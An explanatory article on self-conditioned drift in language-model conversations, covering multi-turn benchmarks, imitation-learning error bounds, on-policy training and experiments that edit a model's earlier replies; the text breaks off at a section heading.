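# Training on a model's own outputs and managing its context as remedies for self-conditioned drift in language models

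## How a model's own replies become a source of drift, and the kinds of remedy

A large language model takes text as input and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use this operation to produce conversation. The model is stateless, meaning it retains nothing between messages, so the application stores the transcript and sends all of it to the model each time the user writes something, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The application then adds the model's new reply to the transcript. At the user's tenth message, the input contains nine of the model's own replies, with nothing to indicate which of them were guesses or mistakes.

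Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, write such a conversation as a sequence $U_1, A_1, U_2, A_2, \ldots$ of user messages $U$ and assistant replies $A$. In that notation the model samples each reply from

$$p_\theta(A_t \mid U_1, A_1, \ldots, U_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during a conversation. The $A$ terms to the right of the bar are the assistant history: the model's own earlier replies, as they stand in the context it reads before the next one.

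A chat model needs the assistant history because a user who writes "make it shorter" is referring to an earlier reply. But the history also contains the model's earlier assumptions, mistakes and concessions, and the tone in which it expressed them. Self-conditioning is the influence of this history on later replies, good or bad. Self-conditioned drift is the harmful case, a cumulative worsening of the model's accuracy, its persona (the character it presents) or the positions it takes.

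The term "self-conditioning" comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), where it describes a narrower pattern, in which a model makes more mistakes once its earlier mistakes are in the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues hypothesize that the training objective causes this. A model learns largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may well be another error. In drift, the probability of getting each step right falls, which differs from errors accumulating by chance at a constant rate. A model with a constant 0.99 probability of getting each step right will still, more often than not, have made at least one mistake by step 69, because 0.99 to the power 69 is just under one half.

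Other research groups have separately described the same influence under other names, including context pollution, self-contamination, contextual or conversational inertia, and self-anchored drift.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. A user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for code to plot a dataset with UMAP, a method that reduces data with many columns to a two-dimensional picture. The model set the distance measure to "jaccard", a sensible choice for yes/no data. Later the user asked for t-SNE, a different method for the same job. With its earlier code in the context, the model rewrote the function and kept the Jaccard setting. The researchers count this as a bug because they found the setting incompatible with the t-SNE solver in scikit-learn, the usual Python library. When they hid the model's earlier replies and left only the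 user's messages, GPT-5.2 wrote t-SNE code without the setting. An AI judge scored the t-SNE answer 3 out of 10 with the earlier replies visible and 8 with them hidden.

The user presumably wanted most of what the model carried over, namely the same table and the same sort of plot, which makes the problem awkward to fix. The most common type of the problem that Huang and colleagues found is "intent override", where the model continues the content or style of an earlier reply although the user has asked for something else. One user asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reflect on its answer and got the same Python tutorial again.

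### Three effects that look alike

A long conversation can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's own replies, such as its length. Models use long inputs less reliably than short ones, whatever the text is. Experiments that replace earlier replies with filler of equal length show that the content of those replies has a separate effect.

The user's messages are the remaining possible cause of drift. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a restaurant in New York and then changes the location to Brooklyn. If the model keeps recommending places in Manhattan, the cause could be the user's first message, which is still in the transcript, or the model's own first list of restaurants. Deleting the list would help only if the list were the cause.

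*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the influence of superseded requests "intent drift". Taken together, the eight models it tested produced fully correct solutions less often when they had to recover the final task from a changing dialogue than when they received it in one message. Giving the models the correct final list of requirements recovered only part of the loss, so losing track of the user's changes explains some of it. The rest might include the effect of the model's own replies, but this test does not isolate that effect. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the user's side and traces the multi-turn drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them.

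The two influences can also reinforce each other. A user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer may push a model into capitulation, giving up a correct or well-founded position under pressure and without new evidence. The concession then remains in the assistant history as the model's own stated view.

### The FULL and SHARDED protocol

Many later studies borrow their experimental design from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and its code is public in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* repository.

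The experiment gives a model the same task in two ways. In one school problem from the data, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the FULL condition, the model gets the whole problem in one message. In the SHARDED condition, a simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and reveals the remaining facts over several turns. If the melting comes last, a model that answers just before that message knows only the rate and the target, so it will work out three hours. That answer is reasonable given the incomplete question, but the next message makes it wrong, and the wrong answer is part of what the model reads while writing its next reply.

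Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and picks whichever fact best fits the conversation. A task-specific check grades every attempted answer, and the best attempt sets the conversation's score. This favours SHARDED conversations, which allow several attempts, over FULL ones, which allow only one. A control called CONCAT puts all the fragments into one message as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their FULL score on CONCAT, so the rewording does little harm.

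Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions, and summaries of document collections. Average SHARDED performance was 39% below FULL. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the set, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics. The 39% is an average of relative losses. They also describe the result as a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative loss of only 28%.

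Performance fell mainly because the models became less consistent. The researchers ran each task ten times per condition and measured the spread of scores. Aptitude, their name for the 90th-percentile score, fell by about 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale in SHARDED conversations. The models could often still solve the task on a good run, but whether a user got one depended largely on chance. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the task into just two messages produced the effect.

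Some of their evidence points to the model's own earlier replies as a cause. On the code and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer within the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9 points, against 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Correct Python programs from SHARDED conversations were also 27% longer than correct programs from FULL ones, as if the model were patching old attempts instead of starting again. In one logged conversation, for example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had to count the calories in Andrew's pastries before the user had named any. It invented four, including a chocolate croissant, and when the user mentioned the real cinnamon rolls and muffins, it added them to the invented list. Its last answer was 45,000 calories, which included the muffins but not the rolls, and the correct total was 85,000.

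These are correlations and anecdotes. An early answer may do harm by staying in the context, or it may only be a sign that the run was already going badly. The step from FULL to SHARDED also changes more than one thing, because the user's information arrives in pieces and the model's replies accumulate between them. Length is unlikely to explain the gap between FULL and SHARDED, since five of the six tasks typically fit within 8,000 tokens, which is short for a current model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, found the gap both with and without retrieval. It also found that splitting a question changes which documents the search returns. Self-conditioning probably contributes to the gap, but a remedy that closes the gap has not necessarily worked by reducing self-conditioning.

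The protocol also measures only task accuracy, on problems with a checkable answer or a reference to score against, so it doesn't test whether a model's character or values stay stable over a conversation. Laban and colleagues describe it as a controlled stress test. Their simulated users never give up or digress, and by the last turn they have always supplied everything the task requires, so the researchers expect larger losses with real users.

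### Measurements on newer models

The original study tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a news report from February 2026, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The report describes the new comparison as SHARDED against CONCAT, so a change of baseline may account for part of the modest improvement.

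Li and colleagues reran the protocol on five models in September 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between FULL and SHARDED was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. They graded only the final answer, whereas Laban's team credited the best attempt, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Among these five models, the newer commercial ones lost less than GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score but only the second-smallest gap, so doing well on the one-message version did not guarantee the smallest loss. Losses also varied greatly by task, and were large on tool calls and database queries but small on summaries.

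Harder conversations clearly reduce accuracy, even in strong models. Tack and colleagues had simulated users reveal details, revise them and switch tasks, twice each, before arriving at a problem with a known answer. On school mathematics, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 98.0% to 82.0%. On real software repairs, the same two models fell much less, from 86% to 80% and from 86% to 84%, but that test had only 50 problems, so the drops amount to three problems and one. Three other models scored zero on the repairs, at least partly because agents such as GPT-5.1 used up their allowed tool calls rather than giving wrong answers. The mathematics result is more informative, but it doesn't separate the effects of the user's changes of mind from those of the model's own earlier replies.

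### Where a remedy can act

To reduce drift, developers can change the context (the text to the right of the bar in the formula for a reply), have the model reason before it commits to a reply, or change the weights.

Context management changes the conversation text given to a model at inference time (while the model is in use). A user can open a new chat and restate the request. An application can prune old replies, rewrite them, or apply compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, usually written by the same model, and continues from there. None of this requires training, but it can remove something the user will refer back to. One person in the logs of Huang and colleagues complained that "the second one is not working", about a reference the model had supplied. If the list of references is no longer in the context, the model cannot identify which one the user means. Editing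 also interferes with prompt caching, in which a provider reuses the computation for an unchanged beginning of the context. Restating the user's requirements, without other changes, recovered only part of the SHARDED loss.

Reasoning models write working text, called a reasoning trace, before the visible reply. In principle this gives the model a chance to check an old assumption before building on it. The early evidence conflicts. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-conditioning on a long arithmetic task, but the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested got lost about as badly as the others.

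Changing the weights means further training, and the origin of the training text matters. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce fixed example replies, usually written by people or by another model. Such data is called off-policy because it doesn't come from the model's own way of responding, known as its "policy". An SFT example of the snowball conversation would probably show an assistant that sensibly asks how fast Jay works. A model trained on it would practice continuing from sensible replies, but not from its own premature answer of "three hours".

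On-policy training uses outputs sampled from the model that is being trained, in the contexts those outputs create. Reinforcement learning is the usual form. The model writes replies, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token, which replace the score. With either method, the model's own mistakes can turn up in the training data, along with a signal about what to do next. This bears on drift only if the training conversations run for more than one turn, because a model trained on single questions never has to continue from its own earlier replies. Tack and colleagues note that developers still train models mostly on single, fully specified requests.

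## The theoretical case for training on the model's own outputs

In ordinary next-token training, a language model predicts each token of an existing text from the preceding tokens in that text. If it predicts the fifth word badly, training adjusts the weights but still supplies the true fifth word when the model predicts the sixth. When the model is in use, there is no true fifth word, so its prediction of the sixth depends on whatever it wrote. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real data and never to its own predictions.

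Conversations have the same mismatch on a larger scale. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neither SFT nor distillation from fixed text trains a model to recover from unfamiliar states its own output leads to. Most of the theory behind using on-policy training as a remedy comes from robotics and predates chat models.

### Error bounds from imitation learning

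Imitation learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to copy an expert such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats recordings of the expert as ordinary training examples. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back, and a clone that drifts there has had little training in how to recover.

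Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert's choice in every state is fixed. In the states that the expert visits, the clone picks a different action with average probability $\epsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the clone and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

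$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The proof bounds the number of steps affected by the clone's first mistake. Before that mistake, the clone sees only states that the expert would also have reached. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at step $t$ in those states, so that the $\epsilon_t$ add up to $T\epsilon$. The first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$ and can affect at most the $T-t+1$ steps from $t$ onward. The expected number of affected steps is therefore at most $\sum_t \epsilon_t (T-t+1)$, which is at most $T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

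This is a worst case, but real examples of quadratic growth exist. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains with the correct previous output as its input. With an error rate of 1% in training, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst-case growth for a language model trained on a teacher's written reasoning.

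Ross and colleagues then measure $\epsilon$ in the states that the learner itself reaches. The bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the proof, imagine that the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner's choice at that step differs from the expert's, and then by at most $u$. The average probability of a difference is $\epsilon$, and going from "all expert" to "all learner" takes $T$ such moves.

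For a chat model, the state is the transcript so far, the action is a reply and the expert is an ideal assistant. An ideal assistant that found a premature "three hours" in the snowball conversation could correct it in the next reply, so $u$ would be small. When no later reply can undo an agent's mistake, such as deleting a customer's files, $u$ can be as large as order $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

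The two bounds also use $\epsilon$ for different error rates, one measured in the expert's states and the other in the learner's own. Training on expert examples directly lowers the first, but the second may be harder to reduce. Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm for reducing it called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It lets the current learner act, asks the expert for the right action in every state the learner reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains on everything collected so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the resulting policies comes close to the linear bound. The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. In experiments, DAgger beat earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

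### A worked example with two error rates

Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns while its history is clean, and on 10% of turns once the history contains any error. Turn $t$ starts with a clean history with probability $0.99^{t-1}$, so out of 100 turns the expected number that start clean is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^{t-1} = \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{0.01} \approx 63.4$$

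The other 36.6 turns start with an error already in the context. The expected number of errors is $63.4 \times 0.01 + 36.6 \times 0.10$, or about 4.3, compared with 1.0 for a model without self-conditioning.

Training could bring the 10% rate down to 2%. Alternatively, the application could restart the conversation every 10 turns, which keeps the 10% rate but leaves fewer turns exposed to it. Each block of 10 then has, on average, $(1-0.99^{10})/0.01 \approx 9.56$ clean turns.

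| | Turns with a clean history | Turns after an error | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-conditioning | – | – | 1.0 |
| Self-conditioning, no remedy | 63.4 | 36.6 | 4.3 |
| Training cuts 10% to 2% | 63.4 | 36.6 | 1.4 |
| Restart every 10 turns | 95.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Both | 95.6 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

Without a remedy, the model averages 0.14 errors over its first 10 turns and about 31 times as many over its first 100. This is the quadratic growth of the first bound, but here it ends once nearly every history contains an error. After that, the total grows by a steady 0.1 errors per turn.

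The restart looks as good as the training partly because the example assumes that restarting loses nothing. A real restart can lose something the user said or will refer back to. If that lost information caused about a third of an error per restart, the nine restarts would be no better than doing nothing. The example also leaves out self-correction, which would reduce drift. If an error affected only the next turn, the model would make about 1.1 errors in 100 turns, and there would be little to fix. On the other hand, using a single 10% rate understates drift, because Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as the share of errors in the history rose.

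### From scheduled sampling to on-policy distillation

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to give language models this kind of practice in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They tested their method, scheduled sampling, on image captioning, among other tasks. At each step in training, the method randomly feeds the model either the true previous token or one the model generated itself. It uses the true token most of the time at first and less often as training goes on.

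Scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score, a measure of word overlap with reference captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so some of the gain probably came from noise of any kind. A model that always trained on its own words scored only 11.2, because it had to learn the task from contexts that were mostly nonsense.

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the targets can be wrong because they still come from the reference sentence, position by position, even when the context comes from the model and differs from the reference. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the procedure trains the model to write "walk" again.

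MIXER uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes the whole sequence and receives one score at the end, so training doesn't force it to put a particular word in a particular place. Starting from random weights would be hopeless with a vocabulary of ten thousand words, so MIXER starts from a conventionally trained model and gradually lets it write more of each sequence. On summarization, translation and captioning, MIXER beat both ordinary training and scheduled sampling when each model wrote its most probable next word at every step.

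*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) fixed the targets in another way, by taking them from a teacher model whose probabilities for each token depend on what the student has written so far. After "I took a walk", a sensible teacher would give high probability to a full stop or "in", and very little to "walk". This is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert that can provide an action for any state.

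The students were T5 models of 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. Compared with ordinary distillation, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on school arithmetic. These figures measure task performance in single replies, so they support the principle but don't show whether it holds in conversations. The students had already been through SFT. Like MIXER and the failed always-sampling run, this suggests that on-policy training works best as a second stage, once the model's own text is good enough to be worth correcting.

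### Forward and reverse KL

The student needs a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not symmetric. With $p_T$ for the teacher, $p_S$ for the student and $v$ for a possible next token, the two directions are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

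Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that assigns low probability to tokens the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes a student for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

If each possible reply at the start of the snowball problem is treated as one token, the teacher gives 49.5% to asking how fast Jay works, 49.5% to listing the missing facts, and 1% to guessing a number. Suppose a small student can learn only two distributions, either a third on each reply or 98% on asking and 1% on each of the others. Forward KL is 0.36 for the even distribution and 1.59 for the concentrated one, so minimizing it selects the student that guesses a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.91 for the even distribution and 0.63 for the concentrated one, so minimizing it selects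 the student that nearly always asks.

Reverse KL is therefore called "mode-seeking", because a student trained with it learns one thing the teacher does and drops the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL often produced better but less varied text, and that the best direction depended on the task. The choice of direction is separate from the source of the training text, and their basic on-policy method used forward KL.

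Reverse KL may have a drawback as a remedy for drift. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that it gives the student little direct penalty for missing teacher behaviour that the student never explores. If a student never writes "my earlier answer was wrong", training with reverse KL may do little to introduce the phrase, even if the teacher would often use it.

### A model's own replies as evidence

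The bounds assume that a mistake takes the model into unfamiliar situations. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem, which concerns what a model infers from its own actions.

In one thought experiment, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In those records, the choice of box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence as the expert's, it predicts with certainty that box 1 holds the prize, although the correct probability is still one half.

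Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In principle, the remedy is to treat the model's own action $a$ as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$ in causal inference. If $\theta$ is the box with the prize, then $P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$ but $P(\theta = a \mid \text{do}(a)) = 1/2$. Opening a box is then no evidence about where the prize is, though the model can still learn from what it finds inside.

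Their second example is a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model tries arm 3 first and wins nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as expert evidence, Bayes' rule gives 33%, so its confidence rises after a failure. In one simulated run, arm 1 was the best, but the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of three such runs. When its actions were treated as interventions, it mostly chose the best arm by the end of all three runs. These three runs only illustrate the effect, and the calculation above does not depend on them.

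Much the same can happen in conversation. The author of a text that states an answer usually had the facts, so a model that guessed "three hours" before the facts arrived may later read its guess as if an informed author had written it. Ortega and colleagues show that more data or a more expressive model does not remove the problem if the experts knew something that the records leave out. In the training they propose, the model acts, an informed expert then reveals the right action, and the model is scored on the probability it gave to that action. They compare this with DAgger. On-policy distillation has a similar form when the teacher knows more than the student.

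They present the language-model case as theory, illustrate it with an invented dialogue about a fast-food menu, and add that the effect should be negligible when the observations already reveal the hidden facts. By the last turn of a SHARDED conversation, the user has supplied every requirement, so a model that reasoned perfectly from the evidence would have little reason to trust its old guess. The remaining losses probably have another cause as well.

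### Objections to the theory

Exposure bias may be small in practice. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), He, Zhang and colleagues prompted a model trained on Wikipedia with 20 to 60 tokens of either real text or its own output, then compared the continuations. Automatic scores differed by about 1%. Human ratings differed by about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the context, and neither gap clearly grew with the length of the text. When they shuffled the words of the real text, the overlap score changed by 6 to 10%, but the damage faded as the model kept writing.

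This is good evidence against the claim that a model's prose inevitably degrades. It is weaker evidence about drift, because a model can recover its fluency while keeping a wrong assumption. The models were also small and wrote short passages with no right answer, whereas the effect Sinha and colleagues found was on correctness.

Next-token training does not always reach the quadratic bound either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that, with the usual loss and a model able to represent its target exactly, the error over whole sequences need not grow with their length. It can grow when the model cannot represent the target, for example when a small student copies a strong teacher. But in that case the paper's worst-case limit applies to every method that adds up step-by-step losses, including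 the DAgger family. Practical results are mixed too. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), where one student learned from several specialist teachers, well-tuned training on the teachers' text did about as well as the on-policy version.

Exposure bias also differs somewhat from self-conditioning. A model could be entirely familiar with transcripts full of errors and still continue them with more errors. Training that model on its own text would not help unless the training also showed it what to do differently. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model which simply relearns from text it has generated will confirm its own delusions. On-policy training therefore probably helps by correcting the model in contexts where it needs correction.

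Reinforcement learning on single questions creates that context only within a reply, where the model continues from its own tokens and may practise recovering from a false start in a long reasoning trace. The linear bound requires a low error rate across all the turns the model will face, but single-turn training tests the model only on the first.

Multi-turn reinforcement learning creates the right contexts but often gives little information about them. If a five-turn conversation ends in a wrong answer, the error may have come from a guess in the second reply, yet a single reward at the end lowers the probability of all five replies. Comparing many sampled conversations can separate the good replies from the bad, but this requires a lot of sampling. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *MAIGO* that such rewards give no dense supervision to the middle turns, where the contamination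 starts. Distillation provides a target for every token, an advantage that *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) also stresses. However, the student's earlier mistakes may also influence a teacher that reads them, so Zheng and colleagues remove the assistant history from their teacher's input.

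## Experiments that edit the model's earlier replies

Because an application resends the whole transcript with every message, a researcher can change the model's earlier replies before the model reads them. If the user's messages stay the same and only the assistant history changes, a consistent difference in the next reply must come from that history. With $S$ for the score of the reply at turn $t$ and $\tilde{A}$ for an edited reply, the effect of the edit is

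$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U_1, \tilde{A}_1, \ldots, \tilde{A}_{t-1}, U_t] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid U_1, A_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}, U_t]$$

Editing the model's earlier replies can test whether they cause drift, whereas the evidence from Laban and colleagues was only correlational. It also shows roughly how much drift context management could reverse, because an application can make some of the same edits. Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy on tasks with a checkable answer, and very few measure character or values.

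### Histories with a chosen share of errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task in which every step is easy. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, adds their values to a running total, and reports only the new total. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the first answer is 57. "Doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) then bring the total to −39.

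All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models did nearly perfectly when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty seems to be keeping the total up to date.

A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. One mistake therefore doesn't make every later turn count as wrong, so a fall in accuracy means the model is making new mistakes.

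The researchers then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so the length of the context caused that loss. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so the errors themselves also lowered it.

Length affected larger models much less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models also pick up the pattern of errors because they are better at in-context learning (picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt). The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but if it is right, making models bigger will not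 remove the problem.

These 2025 models answered without reasoning. Qwen3 models trained to reason did not show the effect, and showing a non-reasoning model only its most recent turns reduced the effect.

For the largest models, correcting the history removed nearly all of the loss at turn 100. This is a best case for context management, because the researchers knew the right total at every turn and could write it in, whereas an application usually doesn't have the right answers.

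### Replacing every earlier reply

An application can remove the old replies without an answer key. Li and colleagues tested a crude version of this on SHARDED conversations they had already recorded. They replayed the user's messages word for word, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged.", and had the same model write the last reply again. This neutralization removes the model's early guesses without replacing them with anything better. The test covered five models and the six task families of the original protocol.

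Neutralization raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 with a 95% confidence interval of .013 to .041. The gap between FULL and SHARDED averaged about .19 for the same models, so neutralization recovered roughly a seventh of it. The average change combines large gains with large losses, so it does not measure how strong self-conditioning is.

| Conversations | Change in score | 95% interval |
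|---|---|---|
| All | +.027 | .013 to .041 |
| Tool calls | +.223 | .181 to .265 |
| Database queries | +.036 | −.007 to .080 |
| Python code | −.133 | −.180 to −.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −.149 | −.186 to −.111 |

The other four models all gained, by about .07 on average. Why DeepSeek V3.2 lost so much is unclear. For code, a plausible explanation is that an early reply often contains a partly correct function, and without it the model has to write the whole program from scattered requirements, though the experiment doesn't test this. Patching an old attempt may produce a bloated program, as in the study by Laban and colleagues, but may still work better than starting again.

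On pass-or-fail tasks, neutralization turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with, the overall success rate rose only from 69% to 75%. A perfect rule for choosing when to neutralize would have raised it to 85%.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. The models ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make them pick the most probable token every time, but their results still varied between runs. Regenerating the last reply will therefore sometimes turn a failure into a success, or the reverse, whatever the history contains. The comparisons did not include regenerating the last reply with the history untouched, which would have measured this noise. Without that baseline, the 50.9%, the 14.7% and the hypothetical 85% are all likely to be somewhat too high.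 The average gain of .027 is more reliable, because random reversals in both directions should roughly cancel over conversations that were not selected for success or failure.

Neutralization also makes the context much shorter, which could help by itself. To check, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the reply it replaced. On 264 conversations tested with both versions, the short filler raised scores by .069 and the long filler by .068. The interval around the .001 difference extends about .04 on either side, so length may have a small effect, but shortening can't explain most of the gain. Huang and colleagues ran a similar filler test on real chats, and Zheng and colleagues ran a replay test for MAIGO.

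Changing what a model does next is also easier than getting it to finish the task. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studies models that repeatedly revise a text in response to exact feedback and sometimes get stuck in a loop. The experiment starts from a point inside such a loop and either keeps or removes the earlier drafts and comments, while the current draft and feedback stay the same. In a pilot with a GLM model and 60 starting points, removing the history raised the share of runs that escaped the loop from 10.0% to 66.7%, but final success stayed between 0% and 5%. In other combinations of model and task, removing the history made escape less likely.

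### Turn Surgery

If neutralization helps some conversations and harms others, it might be better to remove only the harmful replies. To identify them, Li and colleagues developed a procedure called Turn Surgery. It replaces one reply with "Acknowledged.", leaves everything before it unchanged, then replays the user's remaining messages and has the model answer them again. The difference in the final score is the reply's effect, including its influence on later replies.

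They applied it to conversations that had gone wrong. On pass-or-fail tasks, the model had solved the FULL version but failed the SHARDED one. On graded tasks, its score had fallen by at least .10. They selected 237 of the 977 such conversations before seeing any results, and made 1,440 usable edits, about six per conversation.

In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit improved the final score. In two thirds of those, several different edits did. Averaged over conversations, however, 57.6% of the edits left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it.

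The way the conversations were chosen biases the results toward improvement. On the pass-or-fail tasks, every selected conversation had already failed, so an edit could not make the score worse. Each conversation also got about six new attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck alone, six independent attempts would produce at least one success 47% of the time, which is close to the 48.4% of pass-or-fail conversations in which some edit turned failure into success.

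Luck probably doesn't explain all of these successes. For 60 conversations, the researchers ran the edit with the largest effect twice more. In 43 of them (71.7%), the edit had the same effect in all three runs, whether it helped, harmed or did nothing. Successes that came from a 10% chance would rarely repeat so consistently. But these reruns used the edited conversation, not the original, so they can't show how many of the original failures were bad luck. A conversation that failed by chance would probably pass after almost any edit. The 63.7% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often one bad reply caused the failure.

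Turn Surgery is more useful for judging whether old replies do more harm than recent ones, a question on which many products depend. The effect of removing a reply was almost unrelated to its distance from the user's last message (a correlation of −.005) and only weakly related to its relative position in the conversation (−.139), with edits to earlier replies helping slightly more. A rule that drops the oldest replies, or the newest, would often miss the harmful ones. Turn Surgery doesn't provide a better rule, because it identifies a harmful reply only after rerunning the conversation and grading the result.

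An internal signal that marks harmful replies in advance would solve this, and Li and colleagues looked for one in Qwen3-14B, whose weights are public. They compared the model's internal state at the user's later messages with and without each edit. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed that state slightly more than ineffective ones did. When they pooled all the conversations, the difference reversed because the helpful and ineffective edits came from different mixes of tasks.

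How much the model attended to a reply did not predict whether removing that reply would help. The researchers also moved the model's internal state after an edit back towards its original value, to test whether the benefit would disappear. The results on table descriptions weakly suggested that it would, but in a second set of conversations the confidence intervals included zero. No measure worked across all three task families they examined, so applications cannot yet use any of them as a detector.

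### Injected text in a long counting task

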